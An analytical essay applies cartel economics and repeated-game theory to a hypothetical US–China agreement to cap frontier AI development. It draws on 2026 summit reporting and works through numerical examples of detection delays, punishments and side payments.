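# Cartel theory and the stability of a US–China agreement to limit frontier AI

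## What the agreement would be, and how it resembles a cartel

The United States and China could agree to limit their own development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI systems at a given date, and to keep other countries from reaching the same level. No such agreement exists, though researchers have drafted detailed versions. The agreement would closely resemble a cartel, in which rivals agree to limit competition for joint gain. Economists have long studied cartels, and much of what they know concerns why cartels collapse.

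The definition of frontier AI includes a date because a system that led the field two years ago is ordinary now. Building a leading system still takes a great deal of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI. Plans to limit AI tend to start from compute because governments can count chips, and data centres are large and draw a lot of power, while a trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy.

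American companies make the strongest AI systems, and Chinese companies are their nearest rivals. Frontier AI can therefore be called a duopoly, the economists' term for a market with two leading competitors. Both governments want the commercial and military advantages of being ahead, but both would suffer if a powerful system fell into criminal hands or escaped its developers' control. A state that slowed down alone would lose ground to its main rival, so a deal is attractive because it could let both slow down without either falling behind.

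### Two promises

The agreement studied here is a restraint club, in which two states would make two promises. Each would keep its own frontier AI development below an agreed limit, perhaps a ceiling on the compute used to train a single model or a set of abilities that no model may have. Both would also work to stop outsiders, the states and developers that do not belong to the club, from reaching the frontier.

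The two promises can fail separately. Even if both members keep to the limit, a rich third country could buy chips, hire researchers and reach their level after a few years. The members would then have lost the lead that the agreement was meant to protect. A company in a member country could also cause this lawfully, by training a model that stays under the limit and publishing its trained parameters for anyone to download, which is called an open-weight release.

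In the reverse case, the members control the supply of advanced chips so tightly that no third country comes near the frontier, but one member secretly trains a stronger system. Keeping outsiders away does not prevent this cheating. It may even increase the reward for it, since a member that gets ahead of its only serious rival is ahead of everyone.

If the second promise fails, the first can still fail as a result. Members accept slower progress in exchange for safety and a secure place at the top, and an outsider that catches up reduces both. At some point members gain less from complying than from racing, and they may openly drop the limit even if neither side has cheated.

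### How a cartel works, and why its members cheat

The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed two rival owners of mineral springs in 1838, and his example is still the simplest introduction to cartels. In a version with simple numbers, pumping costs nothing, and the price of a bottle in francs is 12 minus the owners' total sales in thousands of bottles. If they agree to sell 3,000 bottles each, the price is 6 francs and each earns 18,000, which is the most they can earn jointly. But if one owner secretly sells 4,000 while the other sticks to 3,000, the price falls to 5 francs, and the first earns 20,000 while the second earns only 15,000. If the second owner then also sells 4,000, the price falls to 4 francs and each earns 16,000. Neither can now earn more by changing only their own output, so both keep selling 4,000 and earn less than they would under the agreement.

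The cheated owner cannot sue, because most countries' laws forbid price cartels and no court will enforce one. The United States and China could sign a treaty, but no court could make either comply. In both cases, the agreement will last only while each member finds it worth keeping.

Game theorists call the owners' problem a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gains by breaking the joint promise, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both break it than if both keep it. The table below shows the same problem for the restraint club. Each cell gives the payoffs for one period, say a year, with the United States first and China second.

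| | China complies | China advances |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **The United States advances** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both members comply, each gets a payoff of C, here 3. If one cheats by secretly advancing beyond the agreed limit while the other complies, the cheater gets D, here 5, and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets P, here 1.

If China complies, the United States gets 3 by complying and 5 by advancing. If China advances, the United States gets 0 by complying and 1 by advancing. The United States therefore does better by advancing whatever China does, and because the payoffs in the table are symmetrical, the same is true for China. So both advance and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both complied. Taking turns cheating would also be worse than both complying, because a country that got 5 one year and 0 the next would average 2.5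 instead of 3.

The numbers are invented. In a single round, only their order matters: D is above C, C is above P, and P is above the payoff for complying alone. Their sizes also matter when the members face the same choice every year, because a member considering cheating must then weigh this year's gain against later losses.

It is debatable whether D exceeds C. Someone who thinks an unrestrained advance endangers the country making it as much as its rival would put D well below 5. If D is 2, complying is the best response to a partner that complies (3 against 2), while advancing is still the best response to one that advances (1 against 0). Two governments in this position would need reassurance about each other far more than threats. The kind of problem the club faces therefore depends on what each government believes about the danger, and their beliefs may differ. The prisoner's dilemma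 is the harder case, and an agreement that survives it would also survive the milder one.

### Matching the parts

Most elements of a cartel have a counterpart in the restraint club. A firm's output corresponds to a state's advance in AI capability, the quota each firm accepts corresponds to the limit, and a secret delivery above quota corresponds to a secret training run. Profit corresponds less neatly to safety plus strategic position, meaning the reduction in the risk of catastrophe that a member gets from restraint, together with its standing relative to everyone else. Nobody can measure that sum in money, and its two parts can conflict, because a secret advance may improve a state's position while making it less safe.

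When a cartel breaks down, its members often fight a price war. The equivalent in the restraint club is a resumed race. Dropping the limit in response to cheating is called reversion, and in the table it moves both members to the cell where each gets 1. The threat of reversion is the club's main deterrent to cheating, as the threat of a price war is for a cartel.

For the restraint club, the equivalent of a new firm entering the market is a third state, or a laboratory in one. Cartels try to keep new firms out, for instance by buying up a scarce input or by cutting prices whenever a newcomer appears. This is called entry deterrence, and for the restraint club it covers anything the members do to make it unprofitable or impossible for an outsider to reach the frontier. Compute is the obvious scarce input.

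The agreement would differ from a cartel in several ways. The United States and China are rivals in security as well as in trade, so each may count the other's loss as a gain, which leaves less joint benefit to share than two spring owners have. A firm in a cartel decides its own output, but each government would have to control private companies that stand to profit from going faster. Firms can try to collude again after a price war, but one state may get so far ahead in the AI race that the other can no longer punish it. A price cartel takes money from its customers, while restraint in AI may benefit outsiders by reducing the danger to them, even if it also denies them the technology.

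### The US–China talks of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. AI came up each time, but none of the meetings produced a limit on its development.

Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the May summit led only to an agreement to hold a new round of talks on AI safety. Former officials argued in the article that such talks show Washington Beijing's advances and weak points. That would be useful in an agreement to limit frontier AI, since each side has to know roughly what the other is doing before it can punish violations. But it could also make Beijing reluctant to say much.

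In September the two governments set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) sets their published statements side by side. The statements are nearly identical, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Both describe the dialogue as a way to exchange views on risks and benefits. The incident channel drew comparisons with the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, but *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that nobody had made clear which incidents it would be used for or what each side would tell the other. The Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) found no major breakthrough in the summit as a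 whole, though some analysts saw value in the working-level contacts.

Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to a Reuters article, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the table's terms, he puts a high value on D. The same article covered a speech on 10 November by the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. This part of the talks comes closest to what a restraint club would need, because two states that want to cap what a model can do must first agree on how to measure it. But sharing test methods doesn't commit either state to stop at any particular result.

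After returning from the 19 November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and to ensure that it stays under human control.

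An understanding of this kind restricts how armies use AI but not what AI either country builds. Bessent said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. It is not publicly clear whether the two governments held the session of the new dialogue that they had scheduled for November.

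Trump spoke against regulation on the same day, in an address to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. He said AI had some "bad elements" that needed careful management, but "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), which took the wording from Bloomberg. CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026) reports that he vowed to block "globalist regulation". The difference matters a little, because opposition to globalist rules might leave room for a private bargain between the two governments, while opposition to robust rules of any kind would also rule out the domestic controls that such a bargain needs. He also said the United States would not allow anything that would "control and stifle" the technology, and it would be hard to describe a limit on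 frontier AI in any other way.

American chip policy is a further obstacle because it already amounts to entry deterrence against China. Days before the summit, the Commerce Department issued a rule on advanced AI chips that requires data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to obtain US licences. According to Business Standard, the rule is meant to keep China and other adversaries from using offshore computing power that runs on American-designed processors. Under an agreement to limit AI, Washington could use the same controls against third countries, with Beijing's help. For now it uses them to hold back China, the partner it would need, and Beijing has little reason to accept a common limit that would freeze it in second place. Bessent said Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind" and that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it may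 still buy while it builds up its own industry.

The two leaders are still on warm terms. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Taken literally, that is a weak basis for a long agreement, because a member has less to lose by cheating if it expects the agreement to end when the leaders who made it leave office. The two presidents plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce still to settle.

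## Theory: when the threat of punishment prevents cheating

Two governments that face a prisoner's dilemma only once will both cheat, but if they face it every year, each can base next year's behaviour on what the other does now. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, gave economists the standard way to analyse such repeated games, or supergames. Under the simplest rule for punishing cheating, both governments comply until one cheats, and then both race permanently.

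Whether that threat deters cheating depends on how much a member cares about the future. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a member gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 3 counts as 2.7 if it is one year away and 2.43 if it is two. A payoff of C every year, starting now, has a total discounted value of C/(1−δ), which is 30 when C is 3 and δ is 0.9.

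A member that cheats gets D this year and P in every later year. It therefore does at least as well by complying if

C/(1−δ) ≥ D + δP/(1−δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1−δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (D−C)/(D−P).

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor. With the payoffs used earlier (D = 5, C = 3, P = 1), it is 2/4, or 0.5. At δ = 0.9, complying yields a total payoff of 30 and cheating yields 14. At δ = 0.4, complying yields 5 and cheating about 5.7, so the agreement fails.

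*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, derives the same threshold of one half for two firms that sell an identical product. A firm that slightly undercuts its rival doubles its profit for one period, but the price war that follows wipes out all later profit. The report also expresses the threshold as an interest rate, with cheating profitable only above 100% per period. A government that discounted the future at 5% a year would have a δ of about 0.95, so by this test alone an agreement to limit AI looks easy to sustain.

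Passing the test makes the agreement possible but doesn't guarantee it. Racing every year is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing course alone. Fudenberg and Maskin proved in 1986 that patient players can sustain almost any division of payoffs that gives each player more than the minimum the other could force on it. The theory doesn't predict which equilibrium two rivals will settle on, as Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge.

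### Slow detection and early endings

The calculation so far assumes that the victim discovers the cheating within a year. If discovery takes T years, the cheat collects D for T years before the race begins, and the condition becomes

δ^T ≥ (D−C)/(D−P).

In effect, the delay lowers the discount factor from δ to δ^T. With the standard payoffs, δ must now be at least 0.71 if discovery takes two years, 0.79 if it takes three and 0.87 if it takes five. Ivaldi and colleagues derive the same formula for firms that fix their prices for T periods at a time. A member with a δ of 0.9 would comply if discovery took six years, but not if it took seven. This assumes the evidence is clear once it arrives, which is often untrue.

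Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models two AI developers whose internal systems stay hidden for a fixed time before release. A longer delay lets a developer build a larger lead before its rival responds, and makes it harder for the two to keep each other to a slow pace. The developers in the model are profit-maximising firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

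Agreements also end for reasons unrelated to cheating, such as a change of president or a crisis over Taiwan. If the chance of this is h each year, a member should multiply its discount factor, δ, by 1−h. For a patient government with a δ of 0.95, a 20% chance each year of the agreement ending this way lowers the effective discount factor to 0.76. The government would still comply if cheating took two years to discover (0.76² is 0.58), but not if it took three (0.76³ is 0.44).

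### When cheating can win outright

Reversion deters cheating only if the victim can still race. A cheat might instead gain a decisive lead, an advantage so large that the other member can no longer punish it. Let q be the probability that cheating produces such a lead, and W the total value of holding it, counted from the following year. Compliance then requires

C/(1−δ) ≥ D + δ[qW + (1−q)P/(1−δ)].

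The terms in square brackets describe the cheat's position next year. With probability q it holds a lead worth W, and otherwise it is in an ordinary race worth P/(1−δ).

Suppose δ is 0.9 and W is 100. Complying is then worth 30 and cheating is worth 14 + 81q, so the agreement fails once q exceeds 16/81, or about 0.20. With no chance of a decisive lead, complying is worth more than twice as much as cheating, but a chance of about one in five eliminates that advantage. The result depends heavily on W, which nobody can measure.

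| Value of a decisive lead (W) | Highest q at which members comply (δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|
| 25 | 1 (cheating never pays) |
| 50 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.09 |

More patience does little to prevent cheating, because a government that cares about its position in fifty years also cares about dominating its rival for that long. A W of 100 is equivalent to 10 a year forever at a δ of 0.9. If the lead is worth 10 a year whatever the discount factor, W grows as members become more patient, and the highest tolerable q never rises above 2/9, or about 0.22.

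The condition also assumes that each member trusts the other to comply. A member that fears its partner will try for a decisive lead has a reason to try first, which makes the agreement even less stable.

Detection speed also matters here because a member has only a limited time, the response window, to answer a secret advance before losing its position. If the victim discovers the advance within that window, q is close to zero, but if it finds out later, q may be close to one. If the window were six months, the six-year detection delay that a patient member could tolerate in the simpler calculation would be far too long.

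The closest case in Ivaldi and colleagues is an innovation that drives one of two firms out of the market. If one arrives with probability ρ in each period, the critical discount factor rises from 1/2 to 1/(2(1−ρ)), which is 0.625 when ρ is 0.2. When ρ reaches one half, no discount factor below 1 is high enough to sustain collusion. In their example, cheating doesn't change the probability of innovation, and the prospect of innovation weakens collusion only by shortening the time it can be expected to last. In a restraint club, cheating through secret work would make a breakthrough more likely. Ivaldi and colleagues also consider collusion on research and development "very unlikely" because research is hard to observe and its results are uncertain and slow to appear.

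Factories resemble trained models in that they outlast the decision to build them. If a firm secretly builds a large plant, its rivals may have no better choice than to adapt. The economist Kai-Uwe Kühn found that firms cannot collude on capacity if demand stays constant and plants never wear out. If demand grows or plants wear out, rivals have new occasions to build, and so to retaliate. A permanently frozen limit on AI looks worryingly similar to the case of constant demand and lasting plants, since a secretly trained model keeps its advantage for as long as the other member keeps to the limit. If the limit rose in agreed steps, the honest member would gradually catch up without breaking the agreement.

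### Temptation when progress speeds up

The gain from cheating may also change from year to year. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, study firms that can observe demand before they set their prices. A firm that undercuts the others in a boom earns more than usual, but loses no more than usual in the price war that follows, because demand will then be average. Firms are therefore most tempted to cheat during booms.

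A member of the restraint club that cheats loses C−P, or 2, in every later year. At δ = 0.6, those losses are worth 3 today. Cheating in an ordinary year gains D−C, or 2, which is less than the loss, so members comply. If a breakthrough raises D to 7 for one year, the gain rises to 4 and the threat no longer deters cheating.

The cartel in the model can survive a boom by cutting its own price until undercutting is no longer profitable, then returning to the higher price when demand falls. An earlier version of the paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), also considers firms that can choose only between the full monopoly price and open competition. Such firms compete whenever demand is high enough. Like the cartel that cuts its price, a restraint club could loosen its limit after a breakthrough so that members would gain less by exceeding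 it. That would be awkward, because the members may need the limit most in those years.

Faster progress does not always have this effect. In a market that grows steadily at a rate g, Ivaldi and colleagues find that the threshold falls to 1/(2(1+g)), or 0.42 at 20% growth, because cheating puts larger future profits at risk. In their analysis, collusion is hardest at the start of a recession, when demand is still high but falling. Accelerating AI progress could therefore strengthen the agreement if both governments expected each year to matter more than the last. It would weaken the agreement if they believed next year's lead would settle the contest, for instance because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their own successors.

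### Agreements with an end date

Suppose both members know that the agreement will last exactly ten years. In the tenth year neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both cheat. Because both will cheat in the tenth year whatever happens in the ninth, neither can threaten to punish cheating in the ninth year, and both cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction, and it gives the same result however patient the members are and however long the fixed term is.

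Cooperation unravels in this way only if the last year is known. If the members think the agreement might end in any given year, they can treat that risk as the h in the earlier calculation. Drafters should therefore prefer a treaty that renews automatically to one with a fixed term. An understanding that rests on two particular leaders is closer to a fixed-term treaty, because an American president's last day in office is known in advance.

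Benoit and Krishna (1985) proved an exception in *Finitely Repeated Games*: under weak conditions, a long but finite game can support nearly any average payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the other can force on it. The one-shot game must have more than one equilibrium, so that players can reward good behaviour with a better ending. The prisoner's dilemma does not qualify because its only equilibrium is mutual racing.

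Relations between the United States and China might qualify, because the two can compete in more than one way. Suppose a managed rivalry gives each side a payoff of 1 a year, an all-out contest of sabotage and sanctions gives each −2, and neither side can do better by being the only one to depart from either pattern. The members can then agree to spend the tenth year in managed rivalry if nobody has cheated and in all-out contest if somebody has. A member that cheats in the ninth year gains 2 but loses 3 a year later. At a δ of 0.9, that loss is worth 2.7 in the ninth year, which is more than the gain, so both comply for nine years.

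The threat is weak because in the tenth year both countries would prefer the managed rivalry, even after cheating. *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1993) showed that when players can renegotiate, the set of sustainable payoffs in a very long game shrinks to either a single payoff or a range of efficient ones.

### Unequal members

So far we have assumed that both members have the same payoffs, but one of them is ahead. The condition must hold separately for the leader and the laggard, each with its own numbers. Suppose a race would give the leader 2.5 a year, because it expects to stay in front, and the laggard only 0.5. Cheating on a compliant partner still gives either of them 5, and if both comply, they have 6 a year to divide. The table shows the results of three divisions if both have a δ of 0.7.

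| Leader's and laggard's payoffs from complying | Leader's critical δ | Laggard's critical δ | Result at δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 0.80 | 0.44 | The leader cheats |
| 3.5 and 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.56 | Both comply |
| 4.5 and 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.78 | The laggard cheats |

An equal division fails because the leader has little to fear from a race. Ivaldi and colleagues find the same problem when one firm has lower costs than its rival, because the low-cost firm has more to gain from undercutting and less to lose in a price war. The two firms can sustain more collusion if the low-cost firm gets a larger share of the market, up to the point where its rival would rather cheat.

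A limit that froze today's ranking might give the leader too much, as in the last row of the table. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) describe a similar outcome in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, which models two states choosing between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly everything. They calculate how bad a loss of control must look to the leader, and to the laggard, before each will pause. In one range of their results, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it worries less about losing control and sees a chance to overtake. The model includes no punishment, so it shows what each state would do from self-interest alone.

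*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds some evidence on the laggard's motives. Pairs of players repeatedly choose between safe development, which moves them one step forward at a small cost, and unsafe development, which moves them one and a half steps. Each round offers a prize of 4, and the race as a whole a prize of 100. The game ends at random after the fifth round, so players don't know in advance which round will be the last. Players who fall behind tend to choose unsafe development. People playing for prizes are a weak guide to governments, but the result suggests that a limit which leaves one member visibly behind will be under strain.

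Side payments can correct a bad division. If the leader in the last row pays the laggard 1 for every year in which both comply, they move to the middle row and the agreement holds. Ivaldi and colleagues also mention compensation in kind and concessions in other markets, which they think firms could hardly arrange without an explicit agreement, but two governments can make such an agreement. One could offer the other chips or tariff cuts, and if the trade truce depended on compliance with the AI limit, a government that cheated would lose both the truce and the AI agreement. *What Determines Cartel Success*, a survey of research on cartels by Levenstein and Suslow (2006), reports that real cartels have used side payments as well as price wars against cheating.

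Members can also change how much each can produce. *Capacity constraints, Mergers and Collusion* (Compte, Jenny and Rey, 2003) shows that when there are two firms and neither has more capacity than the market needs, the critical discount factor equals the larger firm's share of their combined capacity. It is 0.5 if the firms have equal capacity and 0.7 if one has 70% of the total. Moving capacity from the larger firm to the smaller makes collusion easier, because it reduces the larger firm's gain from cheating and increases the smaller firm's ability to retaliate.

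If compute corresponds to production capacity, American chip controls weaken the agreement by leaving China less able to punish American cheating. The United States would still have good reason to hesitate before loosening them, because the chips it gave up would help China in the race if the agreement failed. A strong leader can also help hold a cartel together. Levenstein and Suslow note that a large member sometimes disciplines the rest, as Saudi Arabia has in the oil cartel OPEC. But in an agreement with only two members, the laggard is the only one that can discipline the leader.

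### Whether the victim would carry out the threat

A threat to punish cheating does not deter if carrying it out would hurt the cheated member more than doing nothing. The standard payoffs avoid this problem, because a member whose partner is racing gets 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back.

Now suppose that a resumed race is dangerous enough to lower P from 1 to −2. The critical discount factor falls from 0.5 to 2/7, or about 0.29, so the threat looks stronger. But if holding back still gives the victim 0, the victim would rather hold back than race, and the cheat, knowing this, is no longer deterred. The threat becomes credible again if the cheat's advance has already put both countries in so much danger that holding back gives the victim −3, which is worse than the −2 it gets from racing. The threat's credibility therefore depends on how much danger the victim would add by joining the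 race.

Fudenberg and Koh's model assumes that the risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced of two developers has moved ahead of safety research, so the one behind can catch up without adding to the risk. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate levels, both are possible. When the risk is high, restraint is an equilibrium and unlimited racing no longer is. The threat of an endless race is then not credible, but it is also unnecessary because the leader has its own reasons to stop.

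Both developers in the model face the same risk and know it. Two governments might disagree about the risk, and the agreement would be weakest if the victim feared a race much more than the cheater did.

Punishment doesn't have to last forever. Abreu (1986), in *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames*, showed that the most effective punishments for a group of identical firms combine a stick and a carrot, with a short, very harsh phase followed by a return to cooperation. The harsh phase starts again if any firm refuses to play its part. With only the two choices in the original table, the restraint club has no harsher punishment than a race, since a member can always secure a payoff of 1 by racing. Sanctions or sabotage could push payoffs lower.

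Suppose that a year of such measures gives each member −3, after which both comply again. At a δ of 0.4, where permanent reversion failed, complying is worth 5 and cheating is worth 4.6. Both would also go through with the year of punishment if refusing gave a member −1 and restarted the punishment, because refusing would then be worth −1.4 in total, while taking part is worth −1. Abreu (1988) extended the approach to repeated games in general and showed that one prescribed punishment per player is enough, whatever the violation. For a restraint club, a short punishment also exposes both countries to less danger than an endless race, as long as the measures themselves don't escalate.

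After a violation, the members could still agree to drop the punishment, because both would be better off forgiving the violation than racing or imposing sanctions. A member that expects forgiveness has little reason to comply. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, therefore doubt any threat that hurts the punisher as well as the cheater. They look for agreements in which the two sides never jointly prefer to drop the punishment and go back to cooperating.

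Such agreements exist for the prisoner's dilemma if the players are patient enough. As punishment, the cheat must comply for a time while the victim advances. With the standard payoffs and a δ of 0.9, one year is enough. The cheat gets 5, then 0, then 3 a year, for a discounted total of 29.3, slightly less than the 30 from never cheating. It accepts the year of punishment because returning to the agreement is worth 27, while refusing and facing the same penalty a year later is worth 25.3. The victim gains from the punishment (32 instead of 30), so it has no reason to waive it. In a duopoly where firms compete on price, the same test rules out lopsided bargains, because each firm must get almost a third of the joint profit.

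For a restraint club, penance might mean that the cheat stops its large training runs and opens its data centres to inspectors while the victim trains a system as strong as the one the cheat built in secret. If the victim stopped there, the penance would not make the world's most advanced system any more capable. The cheat would agree only if it still had something to fear from a race. A member that already had a decisive lead would refuse, so the victim has to discover the cheating and demand penance within the response window.

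## Theory: what happens when cheating is hard to see

The threat of punishment works best when a cheated member eventually learns for certain what its partner did, but cartel members often have much less information. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, treated policing a cartel as a problem of information, because an agreement on prices lasts only if the other firms can detect a member's secret cuts. The cheat will deny everything or, as Stigler put it, "blame a disobedient subordinate". A government caught training a forbidden AI system could likewise blame a company, possibly truthfully.

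In Stigler's model, firms can't see each other's prices, so they watch their customers. A firm that loses unusually many regular buyers will suspect a rival of undercutting it, but some buyers leave for other reasons. Stigler calculated how much a cheat could gain before its rivals became suspicious, assuming they did so once their losses were one standard deviation above normal. With two sellers, 20 buyers and a 90% chance that each buyer returns to its usual supplier, the cheat could raise its sales by 9.5%. With 400 buyers, it could raise them by only 2.1%, because random losses are proportionally smaller when there are more buyers.

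*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares detecting cheating to a dice game. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds in 50 but loses 20 may just be unlucky, since a fair die would give a result at least that bad about one time in 12. Losing 40 rounds in 100 would happen by chance about one time in 50, and losing 400 in 1,000 practically never. A member of the restraint club could likewise become more certain by waiting, but by then it might be too late to respond.

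Cheating is also harder to hide when more people know about it. Stigler calculated that if rivals have a 1% chance of hearing about any one secret discount, they have a 63% chance of hearing about at least one out of 100, and are almost certain to hear about at least one out of 1,000. A secret training project that needs hundreds of engineers has a similar weakness, since any of them could leak it. But the calculation assumes that leaks are independent, and a security service that can silence one engineer can probably silence most of them.

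Stigler thought that when detection is slow and incomplete, a cartel must keep its price close to the competitive level so that members gain little by cheating. The equivalent for AI is a loose limit, only slightly below what the two countries would reach by racing. Such a limit would be easier to sustain but would provide less safety.

### Punishing when nobody has cheated

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, asked what a cartel should do if its members can never be sure whether a rival has cheated. Their firms see only the market price, which falls if a rival overproduces but also if demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all raise output to the level they would choose without an agreement (4,000 bottles each in the mineral spring example) for a fixed time, and then go back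 to colluding.

In equilibrium no firm cheats, and all of them know this. When the price falls below the trigger, they therefore know that demand was weak, but they start a price war anyway. If they ignored low prices because they trusted each other, any of them could overproduce without expecting a price war. A firm also would not gain by staying out of the price war on its own.

In this model, repeated price wars help hold a cartel together, although economists had usually taken them as a sign that it was falling apart. Green and Porter thought that American rail freight in the 1880s might be an example. Price wars broke out there about once a year and lasted about ten weeks. By the same logic, a US–China agreement that broke down and resumed several times would not necessarily be failing.

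False alarms are still expensive. Suppose that both members of the restraint club comply, that an alarm nevertheless goes off with a probability of 5% each year, and that any alarm leads to a permanent race. With the standard payoffs (C = 3, D = 5, P = 1) and a δ of 0.9, the race is worth 1/(1−0.9), or 10. The value of the agreement, V, is this year's payoff plus the discounted value of what follows:

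V = 3 + 0.9(0.95V + 0.05 × 10).

This simplifies to 0.145V = 3.45, so V is about 23.8. Without false alarms it would be 30.

Let a be the probability that cheating sets off an alarm in the year it happens. A member that cheats once gets 5, then keeps the agreement with probability 1−a and ends up in a race with probability a. It complies if

23.8 ≥ 5 + 0.9[(1−a) × 23.8 + a × 10].

The right-hand side is roughly 26.4 − 12.4a, so a must be at least 0.21. The club therefore needs about a 21% chance each year that cheating will set off an alarm. Without false alarms, 11% would be enough.

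| Chance of a false alarm each year | Average wait for a false alarm | Value of the agreement | Lowest detection rate that deters cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 30 | 11% |
| 1% | 100 years | 28.3 | 13% |
| 5% | 20 years | 23.8 | 21% |
| 10% | 10 years | 20.5 | 31% |
| 20% | 5 years | 17.1 | 51% |
| 40% | 2.5 years | 14.3 | 91% |

With these payoffs, each additional percentage point of false alarms raises the required detection rate by two points. One point keeps the gap between the risks of complying and cheating the same. The other is needed because false alarms make the agreement less valuable, so a cheat has less to lose. Once false alarms exceed about 44% a year, even certain detection would not deter cheating.

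The required detection rate is 21% if undetected cheating brings no lasting advantage. If it instead has a 10% chance of producing a decisive lead worth 100, the required rate rises to 49%, and at a 20% chance it rises to 63%.

Shortening the punishment makes a false alarm less harmful. If the members race for three years after an alarm and then return to the agreement, its value rises from 23.8 to 27.8. But cheats also have less to fear, so the required detection rate rises from 21% to 51%. Porter found that permanent punishment was often best for cartels that use a trigger price, according to a survey by the economist David Pearce quoted in *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* (2005). A restraint club should hesitate to adopt permanent punishment, because a faulty sensor could then start the endless race the agreement was meant to prevent.

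### Better evidence and pooled reports

Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, looked for the best arrangement in which all firms behave alike, without assuming a trigger price or a fixed length of punishment. They showed that firms need only two levels of output and two sets of prices. The firms cooperate as long as the price stays in the first set, and any other price starts the harshest price war they can sustain. The war ends when the price is in the second set. The firms never use a mild punishment for mildly suspicious evidence. Pearce explains that punishing more often but less severely means acting on weaker evidence, which is worse at distinguishing cheats from honest firms.

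Suppose strong evidence of cheating, such as an undeclared data centre, turns up in 20% of years when a member cheats and 1% of years when it doesn't. Weak evidence, such as an unexplained rise in electricity use, turns up in a further 15% of years with cheating and 5% of years without. If the club races after either kind, the agreement is worth 23.0. If it ignores the weak evidence, the agreement is worth 28.3, and the 20% detection rate is still well above the required 13%. So the club should set a high standard of proof and respond severely when the evidence meets it.

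Members can also get better evidence by pooling what they know. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, study firms that know only their own prices and sales. Each firm reports its sales and pays the others a fixed amount per unit reported, which makes undercutting less attractive. Because the payments give firms a reason to underreport, the scheme makes the cartel more likely to collapse when total reported sales are low. A firm that hides a sale avoids the payment but makes collapse more likely. The risk of collapse also rises if the total exceeds the highest possible demand, which discourages overreporting. Patient firms will report honestly under this scheme if demand is not too unpredictable. The cartel in lysine, an additive for animal feed, worked in much this way in the 1990s.

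Lies are easiest to catch when the members know the true total from another source. If a market is known to buy 1,000 tons and the members' reported sales add up to 900, somebody has lied. For AI, the total could be the output of advanced chip factories, and if the declared chips fell short of it, some would be missing. But this works only for factories that both members can watch. Harrington and Skrzypacz also note that a firm can prove it made a sale but cannot prove it made no others. Similarly, a government can show inspectors its declared chips but has no comparable way to prove it has no more.

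### When quick reactions make things worse

Reacting quickly to evidence of cheating helps when the evidence is clear, but can destroy an agreement when it is noisy. In *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007) proved that two firms selling an identical product cannot collude at all if news arrives in a continuous noisy stream without sudden events, the news reflects only their combined output, and the firms can respond to it quickly.

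Suppose, for example, that a year of cheating moves some indicator by two standard deviations of its normal yearly variation. A club that checks the indicator once a year and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would have a 64% chance of catching the cheating. If it judged each month separately, it would need a much stricter standard to keep that yearly risk at 5%, and its chance of catching a member that cheated all year would fall to 22%.

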